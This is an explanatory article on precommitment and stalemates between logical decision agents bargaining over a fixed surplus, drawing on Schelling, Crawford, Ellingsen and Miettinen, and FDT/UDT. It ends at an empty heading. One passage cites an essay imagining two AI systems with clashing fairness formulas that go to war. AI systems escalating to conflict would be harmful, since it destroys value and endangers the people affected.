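# Precommitment and who commits first when two logical decision agents bargain over a fixed surplus

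## What is the game, and what is a logical decision agent?

In game theory, a bargaining problem arises when two parties can share something of value only if they agree on how to divide it. For example, many prices would leave both the only seller and the only buyer of a used car in a small town better off, but there is no sale unless they agree on one. Each would like the other to believe that it will not change its demand. The classic way to achieve this is precommitment, in which one party binds itself to a demand before the other has acted, and the other must take what remains or get nothing. Since about 2009, a small literature in decision theory has covered the case in which two parties predict each other so well that neither needs a visible act to bind itself. Each acts as it would have bound itself to act. It is then unclear which of them counts as having committed first, and both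 may end up with nothing.

### Dividing ten dollars

Two agents, A and B, bargain over $10. Each demands a whole number of dollars without knowing the other's demand. If the demands sum to at most $10, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. The $10 is a fixed surplus, a sum the agents can share only by agreeing on how to divide it. Zero is the disagreement point, which is what each agent gets if they fail to agree. *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas* (2015) gives the general form, with a surplus of b units instead of $10.

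Three possible demands are enough to show the structure. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B demands $1 | B demands $5 | B demands $9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A demands $1** | 1, 1 | 1, 5 | 1, 9 |
| **A demands $5** | 5, 1 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **A demands $9** | 9, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The even split is an equilibrium because, if B demands $5, A gets nothing by demanding $6 and a dollar less by demanding $4. A 9/1 split is also an equilibrium. A cannot get more than $9 when B demands $1, and B gets nothing if it raises its demand to $2. By the same reasoning, every pair of demands that sums to exactly $10 is an equilibrium, including 1/9.

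It is also an equilibrium, though a wasteful one, for both agents to demand the whole $10. Neither can gain by lowering its demand alone, because the other's demand leaves nothing to claim. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives a larger example, in which fifty players each request a sum and all of them get nothing if more than a tenth ask for $100. If at least seven ask for $100, no single player can change the outcome by requesting a different sum, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to get nothing.

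The pair 9/9 is not an equilibrium, because both agents get nothing and either could earn $1 by lowering its demand to $1. If two capable agents end up at 9/9, something other than ordinary equilibrium reasoning has to explain it. Both 5/5 and 9/1 are equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to choose one over the other. To single out one split, a theorist has to add an assumption. *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas* does this with its own solution concept, under which two players who value money in the same way each ask for half.

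Suppose B learns, before naming its figure, that A will demand $9 no matter what. B's most profitable reply is to demand $1. An agent that always takes the other's commitment as given and chooses the most profitable reply is a best-responder. Best-responders are easy to reach a deal with, but also easy to exploit by committing to a large demand first.

### The ultimatum game

The exploitation is easy to see in the one-sided version of the game, which economists call the ultimatum game. A proposes a split of the $10 that gives B at least $1. If B accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing.

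Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best, given what it now knows. Once A has offered $1, nothing B does can increase the offer. Accepting makes B a dollar richer than refusing would, so a causal decision agent accepts. If A knows that B is a causal decision agent, it offers $1 and keeps $9. People in laboratory versions of the game often reject such offers, which economists have traditionally attributed to spite, a taste for fairness or concern for reputation.

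B could do better by making a commitment, an act that removes or penalises some of its own later options. It might deposit $20 with a friend, who keeps the money if B accepts less than $9. Accepting $1 would then leave B $19 worse off than refusing, so even a causal agent would refuse. If B arranges this before A makes its offer, and A knows about it, the deposit is a precommitment and A has to take it into account when choosing what to offer.

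A responds to B's policy, a rule that fixes what B does in every situation it may meet, including offers that A never makes. Suppose B's policy is to accept t dollars or more and refuse anything less. A best-responding proposer who knows t gets nothing from any offer below t and keeps 10 − t dollars by offering exactly t. A therefore offers t for any t up to $9. At $10, A has nothing to gain, so it has no reason to make the offer. If B sets t at $9, it gets $9 and never has to refuse anything. A milder policy would refuse a low offer only with some probability, but this simpler one is enough to set up the problem.

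A causal agent without the $20 deposit cannot have this policy, even if it wants A to believe it does. The agent will accept the $1 offer when it arrives, and A knows this if A predicts well.

### Acting as one would have precommitted

A logical decision agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. The standard illustration is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a ride to the city if the agent promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy, and the agent counts its death as a loss of $1,000,000.

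Once in the city, a causal agent sees that paying cannot change whether it was rescued, so it keeps the money. But it can predict this while still in the desert, so it cannot honestly say that it will pay. The driver notices and leaves it to die.

A logical decision agent considers what follows if its procedure, given the input "I am now in the city", returns "pay". That output determines both what the agent does at the cash machine and what it knows about itself in the desert, which the driver reads on its face. Arbital's *An Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Everyone Else*, a dialogue for lay readers, compares this to pocket calculators on Earth and Mars that must agree on 2 + 2 though no signal passes between them. The driver would leave behind an agent that would refuse to pay, so the agent pays. Like the driver, the agent is selfish in the story, and it pays without any gratitude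 or sense of honour.

If the driver misjudges 1% of agents who would pay and 1% of those who would not, an agent disposed to pay loses $10,990 on average, compared with $990,000 for an agent that is not. With these stakes, paying is the better disposition as long as the driver's accuracy exceeds about 50.03%.

A causal agent with enough warning would reach the same result by signing a contract or hiring someone to punish it for not paying. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had, and save the expense. A logical agent therefore does what it would have bound itself to do, without a separate act of commitment.

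*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) discusses a game by the philosopher Edward McClennen in which the second mover always gains by exploiting the first. The first mover foresees this and plays safe, and each gets 2. If the second mover could bind itself not to exploit, the first would get 4 and the second 3, or perhaps 2.8 if binding itself uses up 0.2. A logical decision agent keeps the 0.2 because it can hold to its policy without being bound, but the first mover still has to know about the policy. If the second mover privately resolves not to exploit and the first does not know it, the second gets 1, its worst result. Similarly, B's policy of refusing less than $9 is worth having only if A is likely enough to notice it. Suppose that A notices the policy with probability q and otherwise offers $1, which B refuses. B then expects 9q dollars, which is more than a certain $1 only when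 q is above one in nine.

Not everyone agrees that rationality requires this. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical essay, considers a puzzle in which an agent can take an open box and a further $1,000 in plain view. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the box if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. The essay argues that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though most agents who do so find the box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the puzzle has the same structure as the hitchhiker's, and that a theory whose followers predictably die in deserts is a poor guide to choice. The two sides disagree about whether to judge an act by its consequences from here on or by how agents disposed to it fare overall. A bargaining analysis doesn't have to settle this, because an agent known to refuse $1 will receive different offers from one known to accept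 it, whichever of them is rational.

The hitchhiker also differs from B in that the hitchhiker's reliability benefits the driver, who earns $1,000 from it and so has good reason to welcome it. B's refusal creates no new value and only moves dollars from A to B, so A would want to resist it.

### Timeless, updateless, functional

"Logical decision theory" names a family of theories that differ in what they let the agent vary and how they treat new information.

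- Timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in 2010, adds the agent's computation to a causal model of the world and has the agent choose that computation's output, while still taking its latest observations as given.
- Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), has the agent choose the response that looks best from its original state of belief, even after it has learned more.
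- Functional decision theory has the agent ask which output of its decision function would yield the best outcome. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, present it as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's.

A problem in Yudkowsky's 2009 post, *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, distinguishes the first two. An honest and accurate predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $1,000. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $499,500 on average. After heads, the agent knows it cannot get the million. Yudkowsky thought the agent should pay but admitted he had no general theory that gave this answer. An updateless agent pays because learning the result does not change which policy looked best beforehand.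 A bargainer that keeps to its policy after hearing the other side's demand is updateless in the same sense.

The contrast between causal and functional theory fits in two lines. Write V for the value of the outcome, x for what the agent has observed, and do(…) for setting one variable in the agent's model by hand and letting only what depends on it change:

CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(my act = a), x)

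FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(my decision function's output on x = a))

In the city, changing "my act" leaves the rescue untouched, while changing "my decision function's output" also changes the driver's prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent should really choose among whole policies, and that this matters in some problems with several agents. The ultimatum game looks like one, since how B would respond to offers it never receives determines which offer it does receive. The second formula also needs a map of what depends logically on the agent's output. Nobody has a general method for drawing one, which Yudkowsky and Soares concede is a large gap.

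### Predicting the other agent

If the agents are computer programs, A may be able to predict B by running a copy of B's code on each possible offer to see which ones B accepts. Dai's paper starts by treating the agent as a program and the world as a larger program that calls it. The agent's choice of output changes what happens wherever the world calls that program, including inside a predictor. It also changes the output of any logically equivalent program, even one written differently.

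If program A runs program B, and B's first step is to run A, neither finishes. Arbital's dialogue describes one way around this, in which each program can observe the other's reasoning after a delay. Another way is to prove something about a program without running it, just as we can know that the sum of two even numbers is even without adding them.

Prediction doesn't have to be perfect or technical. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that errors in a model weaken the link between prediction and act but don't remove it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) likens modelling another agent's decision function to judging the agent by its reputation, something people routinely do when they bargain.

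The hitchhiker's problem is tractable because the story fixes how the driver responds to the predicted choice. Yudkowsky acknowledged in a 2009 post that his theory worked only in such cases, or where symmetry let an agent infer the other's choice from its own. A logical B facing a best-responding A is in the hitchhiker's position and collects its $9. But A may also be a logical agent, and may regard B's policy as dependent on its own. What happens when each agent sees that it would gain by refusing to take less than $9 if the other predicted the refusal?

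## Why does committing first pay in ordinary bargaining, and what happens when both sides try it?

Economists have studied a version of this question since the 1950s. Their bargainers are people, firms and governments, who can bind themselves but cannot read each other's minds. They must commit through a visible act at a particular time, so it usually makes sense to ask who committed first.

### Schelling's argument

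The classic account comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) begins by observing that a bargaining range has no natural stopping point. If A and B are about to settle on $5 each, A knows that B would take $4 rather than nothing, and B knows the same about A. Whatever deal they reach, at least one of them would have accepted less rather than get nothing. Schelling therefore looked to bargainers' tactics to explain the outcome, particularly the tactic of giving up one's own freedom to retreat.

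His main example is a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer can say that $16,000 is the limit, but the seller has no reason to believe it. Suppose the buyer instead makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. At a price of $19,000, the buyer would gain $1,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet. The buyer is now better off refusing any price above $16,000, so the seller can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

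Like B's policy of refusing low offers, the bet works only if the other side knows about it. It must also be hard to undo, but a third party to a contract can be persuaded to cancel it. B's $20 deposit with a friend, which supports its demand for $9, has the same weakness. A could offer the friend a few dollars to release B, and threaten to make no deal otherwise. A would pay up to $8 for this, since it could then offer B $1 instead of $9. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that it costs too much to bring them all into the negotiation.

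Real bargainers have other ways to commit themselves. Union leaders may persuade their members that anything under $2 an hour would be a failure, so that the leaders would lose their positions if they accepted $1.60. A government may send negotiators whose mandate only the legislature can change, when the legislature will not meet again before the deadline. Schelling warns that neither side can be sure how strong such a commitment is, and that a bargainer may get stuck at a demand the other side cannot meet.

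Schelling isolates the importance of timing by imagining a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever first attaches them to an offer wins, because the other side can only take the offer or leave it. He then has the two parties bargain by post. A letter binds its writer on signing, but the other party learns of it only when it arrives. Both may sign before either letter is delivered, and then there is no sale, although both would have preferred one.

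In the postal version, it can help to be known to receive no mail. The other bargainer's letter then cannot act as a deterrent, so the other bargainer has to be the careful one. Fear of a clash can also keep people from committing at all. If a clash does happen, both sides would like to undo it, but each wants the other to give way.

### Attempts that may fail

Vincent Crawford formalised part of this argument in 1982. In his model, two bargainers announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each bargainer privately learns the penalty for backing down, then decides whether to do it. An announcement therefore commits a bargainer only if the penalty turns out to be large enough. According to Dutta's (2011) summary in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, the main result is that disagreement can occur, and that every equilibrium carries some risk of it when large penalties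 are improbable.

A simple case, which is not Crawford's own model, shows why weak commitments can make conflict harder to avoid. A and B have $10 to divide, and each may try to lock in a demand for $9. Each attempt holds with probability q, independently of the other. If neither holds, they get $5 each. If only one holds, that side gets $9 and the other gets $1. If both hold, both get nothing.

If B doesn't try, A gets $5 by not trying either. By trying, it expects 9q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 4q, which is better for any q above zero. If B does try, A expects 1q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q by holding back. By trying too, it expects

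9q(1 − q) + 1q(1 − q) + 5(1 − q)² = 5(1 − q²).

This exceeds 5 − 4q when 5q² is less than 4q, so when q is below 0.8. For any q between zero and 0.8, trying is therefore A's dominant choice, meaning that it is better whatever B does. B is in the same position. With q = 0.5, the expected payoffs to A and then B are:

| | B tries | B does not try |
|---|---|---|
| **A tries** | 3.75, 3.75 | 7, 3 |
| **A does not try** | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

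Both sides try to commit, and each expects $3.75 instead of the $5 it would get if neither tried. Together they lose $2.50 on average, because one time in four both attempts hold and the whole $10 is lost.

The figure of 0.8 comes from A's possible gain and loss. A's attempt to commit matters only if it holds. It then raises A's payoff from $5 to $9 if B's attempt fails, and lowers it from $1 to nothing if B's attempt also holds. A therefore risks $1 to gain $4, which is a good bet unless B's attempt holds more than 80% of the time. Weak commitments encourage both sides to try because the other side's commitment is less likely to hold.

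When q is above 0.8, each side wants to try to commit only if the other doesn't. If q = 1, attempts never fail, and in two of the equilibria one side takes $9 while the other gives way. In a third, each side tries with probability 0.8. Both are then locked in 64% of the time, and each gets only $1.80 on average.

### Choosing how much to demand

The illustration fixes the demand at $9, but a bargainer would normally choose it. If the only available demand is d dollars, with d above 5, a side that tries to commit risks losing 10 − d dollars to gain d − 5. Trying is worthwhile as long as the other side's attempt holds with probability below (d − 5)/5. This threshold rises from 0.2 for a demand of $6 to 1 for a demand of $10, because a larger demand leaves the other side with less to lose by trying to commit too.

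In Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen's 2008 model, bargainers choose their demands, may wait instead of committing, and pay a small cost if they attempt a commitment. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) reports that this small cost can make an impasse considerably more likely than in Crawford's model, although a cost might be expected to discourage attempts.

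Suppose A and B plan to commit to compatible demands, such as 5/5 or 6/4. At least one of them is asking for $5 or less. That side could get at least as much by waiting, since it would receive what the other leaves if the other's attempt holds and $5 if it fails. Waiting also saves the cost of committing, so the compatible plan breaks down. The other side, now facing an opponent that has made no commitment, does best to demand all $10. If that attempt holds, the waiting side gets nothing whether or not it commits. If the attempt fails, a successful commitment would bring the waiting side $10 instead of $5. It therefore commits to $10 too, provided that the cost is below 5q(1 − q).

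Ellingsen and Miettinen found that, with a small enough cost and any q below 1, mutual attempts of this kind are the only outcome left after repeatedly ruling out choices that are worse whatever the other side does. Conflict then occurs with probability q². If attempts hold 99% of the time, there is a 98% chance of no deal, and each side expects about ten cents before subtracting the cost of trying. If attempts never fail, a bargainer facing a demand for everything gains nothing by resisting, so either side may take it all. A third outcome, with a high probability of conflict, also remains. Even a small chance of failure removes the outcomes in which one side gives way. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that the result concerns commitments that bargainers can attempt only before negotiations start.

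Miettinen and Vanberg call a failed commitment one with a loophole. For example, a country might justify its position in climate talks by its low emissions per person, but can then concede if new measurements show that they are higher than it thought. Miettinen and Vanberg extend the model to three or more parties that can try again if talks fail. There is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay when a deal needs everyone's consent, but every equilibrium is efficient when a deal can leave at least one party out, because the parties compete to be included. A and B cannot benefit from this competition because neither can make a deal without the other.

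A stalemate can also be temporary if the parties can keep talking. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments lapse at random times. The bargainers begin with incompatible demands and wait until one commitment lapses, then agree. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms. The one-shot division of $10 has no later round in which to recover the money.

These results depend on uncertainty about whether a commitment will hold. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) write in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* that in models where both sides know what they would lose by backing down and can choose to accept that loss, the outcome is efficient and commitment typically affects only how the surplus is divided. In a more recent model, from Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, the ability to commit depends on the demands, because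 a modest demand leaves the other side more room to back down. Bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately in that model, though other equilibria involve delay.

### Unequal power to commit

Schelling expected the two sides to differ in how well they can commit. If only some members of a society regard "cross my heart" as binding, and everyone knows who they are, those members have the advantage. A buyer who belongs to the group can make a final offer of $16,000, while a seller who doesn't belong can only claim that $19,000 is final. A union that negotiates with many employers has a similar advantage over an employer that deals with no other union, because only the union can stake its reputation on the dispute. Democratic and totalitarian governments may also differ in how well they can use public opinion to commit themselves.

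In the $9 illustration, suppose A's attempts to commit hold with probability a and B's with probability b. If both try, A expects 5 + 4(a − b) − 5ab and B expects 5 − 4(a − b) − 5ab. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, A gets $5.55 on average and B gets $2.35. A does better than an even split, even though together they lose an average of $2.10.

A larger advantage in reliability can prevent the waste altogether. Trying to commit risks $1 to gain $4, so it is worthwhile only if the other side's attempts hold less than 80% of the time. Suppose that a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. A still wants to try, because B's attempts hold only half the time. B expects $1.40 by holding back and $1.15 by trying, so it holds back. A then expects $8.60, and they always reach a deal. B would benefit from making its own commitments more reliable, but if both sides' attempts held 90% of the time, there would again be no way to tell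 which of them should give way.

### An experiment with binding commitments

Chlaß and Miettinen tested how people use commitments before an ultimatum game. They recruited 288 students in Jena, Germany, and paid them according to their choices. In each of 16 rounds, a proposer and a responder who had not met before divided €12. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing, so €10 was at stake.

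Each student took part in one of three treatments. In the plain ultimatum game, the responder chose the lowest offer they would accept, but the proposer did not see this minimum before making an offer. In the unilateral treatment, the proposer saw the minimum before making an offer, and the responder could not accept less. In the simultaneous treatment, both sides chose binding minimums at the same time, saw each other's, and then played the ultimatum game.

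If everyone is selfish and expects the others to be, the proposer should take everything in the plain game. In the unilateral treatment, the responder should commit to €10 and leave the proposer with the €2 it can get anyway. Chlaß and Miettinen predict the same result when both can commit, because a proposer gains nothing by committing when it can wait and fit its offer to the responder's demand. This prediction assumes that proposers avoid a choice that can hurt but never help them. Without that assumption, any compatible pair of commitments that leaves the proposer at least €2 is an equilibrium.

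The table compares the predictions with the estimated payoffs at the end of play, rounded to the nearest half euro. The proposer's payoff comes first.

| Treatment | Predicted | Estimated at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ultimatum game | €12, €0 | €6, €3.50 |
| Only the responder commits | €2, €10 | €5.50, €6 |
| Both commit | €2, €10 | €6, €6 |

Commitment helped the responders, who earned an average of €1.24 more over all rounds in the two commitment treatments than in the plain game, and about €2.30 to €2.40 more by the end. They still fell far short of the prediction. Their commitments averaged about €6.45, and nobody committed to €10. In the plain game, seven proposers tried to keep €10 or more, 39 times in total. People were less greedy when committing as responders than when proposing, although the incentives were nearly the same.

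The proposers surprised Chlaß and Miettinen by committing when they had nothing to gain from it. In the last rounds of the simultaneous treatment, almost everyone in both roles committed to €5 or €6, which nearly eliminated failed deals. Compared with the plain game, agreement at the end was about 21 percentage points more likely when only responders could commit and about 26 points more likely when both could. Responders did not come out clearly ahead of proposers in either commitment treatment. Chlaß and Miettinen conclude that responders came out ahead when only they could commit, but the results show no significant difference over the 16 rounds. The peer-reviewed version, *Commitment in sequential bargaining* (2026), reports the same overall pattern.

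A simple dislike of unequal outcomes does not fully explain these results, because it should have restrained the proposers in the plain game as much as the responders in the unilateral one. Chlaß and Miettinen favour explanations in which people resent having their options restricted, or want both sides to have similar opportunities. A responder who commits to half leaves the proposer a reasonable deal and little reason to retaliate. Insisting on half may also have evolutionary roots. In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen finds that when the size of the surplus is certain, evolution favours accepting any share of at least half and refusing anything less.

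The experiment is weak evidence about the 2008 model, because commitments in the experiment never failed. The students risked a clash, but they had none of the loopholes that, in theory, make it unavoidable that both sides try to commit. They also had 16 rounds to learn that most people expected an even split. Chlaß and Miettinen describe another experiment, by Chen and colleagues (2024), in which responders chose how costly it would be to back down. Many chose a cost too low to bind them fully, and responders committed in much the same way whether or not they would learn what the proposer had committed to. People may not respond to the danger of a clash as sharply as bargainers in the models do.

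### What prediction changes

Now suppose that A and B can each work out the other's policy. They don't need to arrange a deposit, so there is no friend for the other side to bribe, and a policy that an agent follows reliably has few loopholes, so q in the illustration is close to 1. This doesn't settle who gives way, because at q = 1 there is one equilibrium in which A takes $9 and another in which B does.

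In Schelling's postal society, B gives way if A's letter of commitment arrives before B has signed anything. If the agents can predict each other well enough, B may know what A will sign before A signs it, and A may know how B will respond, so signing first no longer guarantees an advantage.

Prediction also undermines the argument that trying to commit is dominant, because that argument holds B's choice fixed while comparing A's two options. If A and B run the same decision procedure on the same information, they either both try or both hold back. At q = 0.5, each gets $3.75 if both try and $5 if both hold back, so a logical decision agent facing its own copy would hold back. Two agents with different procedures are not guaranteed to make the same choice.

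Finally, the commitments in these models are fixed numbers, chosen without knowing the other side's. Schelling pointed out that a threat has to be conditional, because it must specify how one side will respond to each of the other's choices. Agents that predict each other can also make their demands conditional on each other's policies. A could demand $9 from any agent that would give way to that demand, and $5 from any other. If B has the same policy, A's demand depends on whether B would give way, which depends on what B predicts about A.

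## Why do two logical decision agents reach a stalemate?

When each agent's demand depends on the other's policy, neither can simply look up what the other will do. The problem is easier to see if the agents choose from a short menu of policies, which then determine their demands.

### Three policies

Suppose A and B each adopt one of three policies: hold out for $9, demanding it whatever the other does; hold out for $5 in the same way; or best-respond, asking for whatever the other's demand leaves.

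When both agents are best-responders, each waits for the other's demand. Once they expect a particular split of the $10, whatever it is, neither can gain by changing its own demand. The table uses an assumed split of $5 each, with A's payoff listed first.

| | B holds out for $9 | B holds out for $5 | B best-responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A holds out for $9** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 9, 1 |
| **A holds out for $5** | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
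| **A best-responds** | 1, 9 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

If neither agent randomises, there are three equilibria. In two of them, one agent holds out for $9 and the other best-responds. In the third, both hold out for $5. Two best-responders are not in equilibrium, because either could gain $4 by holding out for $9 instead.

The even equilibrium is fragile. Once B's policy is fixed, A never gains by insisting on $5 instead of best-responding, and A loses a dollar by insisting if B holds out for $9. Insisting is valuable only because B predicts it. If B comes to think that A best-responds with probability p, holding out for $9 brings B an average of 9p dollars, which is more than $5 when p is above 5/9.

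### Chicken, one level up

Without the middle policy, the table has the structure of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other. From best to worst, the outcomes for each driver are to keep going while the other swerves, for both to swerve, to swerve alone, and to crash. The corresponding payoffs here are $9, $5, $1 and $0.

In the original game, the agents choose demands, and an agent that best-responds to a known demand never clashes with it. Now the agents choose whether to best-respond, and they clash over that choice instead.

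Suppose B holds out for $9 with probability h and otherwise best-responds. A expects 9(1 − h) dollars from holding out and h + 5(1 − h) = 5 − 4h from best-responding. These are equal when h = 0.8, so in the symmetric mixed equilibrium each agent holds out with probability 0.8. Both hold out and reach a stalemate 64% of the time, and each agent expects $1.80. Holding out for $5 instead would bring only $1 on average. Bargainers whose attempts to commit never fail face the same payoffs and get the same result.

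This equilibrium shows how much the agents can lose through conflict, but not why a logical decision agent would hold out. Such an agent holds out because it expects the other to predict its policy. A reasons that if its decision procedure returns "hold out for $9", B will foresee this, and B's most profitable reply will be to demand $1. A therefore concludes that it should hold out. But B can reason the same way about A, so both demand $9 and get nothing.

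Each agent assumes that the other's policy depends on its own, and not the other way round. Functional decision theory requires a map of logical dependence. A draws an arrow from its own policy to B's, while B draws one from its own policy to A's. The arrows cannot both be right if one policy has to come first, but without a general method for drawing the map, neither agent can tell whether its own arrow is wrong.

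A causal decision agent would avoid the stalemate, because on learning that B demands $9 it would take the remaining $1. A logical decision agent also knows that it could gain $1 by giving way. But B held out because it expected to face a best-responder, an agent that gives way on learning B's policy. If A is disposed to take the dollar, B was right to hold out. A therefore keeps to its policy, and B keeps to its own for the same reason. The result is a stalemate of mutual precommitment, in which both agents hold out because each expects the other to give way.

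Two agents can reach a stalemate even if each thinks the other is unlikely to give way. Suppose A thinks that B would give way with probability y if it predicted that A would hold out, and that B would take $9 and leave A $1 if it predicted that A would yield. Holding out then brings A an average of 9y dollars and yielding brings $1, so A holds out if y is above one in nine. If each agent puts the other's probability of giving way at 20%, each expects $1.80 from holding out, so both hold out and get nothing. The threshold rises to five in nine if A expects an even split from yielding.

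### Regress, collision and surplus

Two agents can also end up with nothing for reasons other than stubbornness, and the remedies differ.

In a regress, neither policy settles. Suppose A's rule is to demand whatever B demands, while B's rule is to demand $5 if A demands $9, and $9 otherwise. If B demands $9, so does A, so B should demand $5. But then A also demands $5, so B should go back to $9. No pair of demands satisfies both rules. Two programs that each begin by running the other get stuck in a similar way. If a deadline passes before either agent has a figure to submit, there is no deal, even though neither demanded too much.

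In a collision, both agents have settled on incompatible policies, as when A and B each hold out for $9. More time to think would not help, because neither agent has anything left to work out. *The Commitment Races problem*, an essay on agents that rush to bind themselves, points out that the drivers in Chicken may both throw out their steering wheels before either learns what the other has done.

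Two agents can reach a stalemate when their policies allow too many equilibria. Suppose two best-responders are dividing $10, and each demands what the other leaves. Eleven pairs of whole-dollar demands satisfy both rules, from 0/10 to 10/0, and any of them would work if both agents expected it. But if A expects 9/1 and B expects 1/9, both demand $9, which adds up to more than $10, even though neither agent was committed to a particular share.

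In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) object to an earlier method that looks for choices consistent with every player's conditional strategy. They argue that many interesting cases have several consistent solutions or none, so the method doesn't give an agent a procedure it can follow.

Solving one of these problems can cause another. An agent can end a regress by guessing the other's demand and working through a limited number of best replies from there. Suppose each agent guesses that the other demands $1. The best reply is $9, and the best reply to that is $1. If both stop after one step, each demands $9, and the demands are incompatible. If both stop after two, each demands $1 and $8 goes unclaimed. If they start from a guess of $5, they demand $5 however many steps they take. The procedure always ends, but the outcome depends on the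 starting guess, and the agents have no shared rule for choosing that guess.

### How symmetry ends the regress

In his 2009 post *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky describes the regress using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

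Suppose agents A and B can each predict the other. If B would cooperate regardless of what A does, A does better by defecting. A therefore wants to cooperate only if B would cooperate exactly when A does. B wants to impose the same condition on A, so A's condition is about B's condition, which is about A's, and so on without end.

Symmetry makes it unnecessary to work through these nested conditions. If both agents apply the same reasoning to the same problem, each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion. They will either both cooperate or both defect, so neither can exploit the other, and both prefer mutual cooperation. J. V. Howard, quoted by Barasz and colleagues, compares the players to two good students who must get the same answer to the same sum.

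Yudkowsky asked what happens when many agents have asymmetrical choices and each wants its decision to depend on how the others' decisions depend on its own, but he had no general answer. The same post includes a puzzle from the economist Robin Hanson, in which ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer the four outsiders an eighth each and keep a quarter each for themselves. All six members of the new majority are better off, so the first deal collapses, but the second can be broken up in the same way. A and B avoid this problem because no deal can leave either of them out. They still have to choose among the many stable ways to divide the $10, and that is where they have difficulty.

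### Exact copies

Suppose A and B are copies of one program, receive the same input and know all this. Whatever policy A chooses, B chooses too, so only the outcomes on the diagonal of the policy table are possible. If both hold out for $9, they get nothing. If both choose either of the other policies, they get $5 each. Randomising cannot improve on this, because copies that draw their demands in the same way have the same expected payoff, and two equal payoffs from a $10 surplus cannot exceed $5 each.

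*Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* applies this reasoning to the ultimatum game, where the players have different roles. Adam proposes how to divide $100 with Becky. If Adam has committed to offering one cent and Becky has committed to refusing anything below $99.99, they both get nothing. The essay recommends choosing precommitments for both roles at once, offering $50 as Adam and refusing less than $50 as Becky. An opponent who reasons the same way will have a compatible policy.

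Being copies is not enough to justify that figure. A copy that learns it is the proposer has different information from one that learns it is the responder, so the two don't have to do the same thing. They share a plan for both roles. In the $10 game, the plan might be for the proposer to keep k dollars and the responder to accept the rest. A copy that has not yet learned its role, and has an even chance of either, expects half of k plus half of 10 − k, which is $5 for every k. Any such plan prevents a collision, but an agent that cares only about its own average payoff has no reason to prefer an even split to 9/1. Once it knows that it is the proposer, it would like k to be 9.

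A reader's comment on the essay raises the same difficulty. A single algorithm controlling both players will choose an 80/20 split if its utility function favours that, and if the players reason separately, someone still has to choose a joint utility function. Another comment replies that an even split is a natural meeting point because most people would pick it. That may well be true, but it concerns what bargainers expect of each other and doesn't follow from their being copies.

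The agents may also differ in what they get without a deal. Suppose A gets $2 and B still gets nothing. One even-handed rule gives each agent $5. Another gives A its $2 first and divides the remaining $8 equally, so that A gets $6 and B gets $4. Copies would use the same rule, but if A and B come from different designers, A might demand $6 while B demands $5. These demands exceed the surplus by $1, so the deal would fail, leaving A with $2 and B with nothing. *The Commitment Races problem* imagines two AI systems that resolve to punish bullying but use different formulas to decide which demands count as bullying. When they meet, they go to war. One commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* had read no convincing argument that most superintelligent agents would converge on beliefs or notions of fairness that let them coordinate.

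Even agents in equal positions may not be similar enough to avoid a stalemate. Suppose A thinks there is a probability c that B will make the same choice as A, and that otherwise B will best-respond. If A best-responds, it gets $5 either way. If it holds out for $9, it gets 9(1 − c) dollars on average, which is more than $5 when c is below 4/9. The argument against holding out, which works for exact copies, can therefore fail even when the agents' choices are still correlated. At c = 0.4, for example, A expects $5.40 from holding out. If B makes the same estimate, it holds out as well, and both get nothing.

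Some game theorists would reject the appeal to symmetry for another reason. Barasz and colleagues quote Ken Binmore, who argued in the 1980s that a rational player must be able to cope with opponents who reason differently, and to exploit their mistakes. Binmore compared a player who assumes that everyone reasons alike to a bridge expert who keeps losing and explains that the play was correct.

### Programs that read each other

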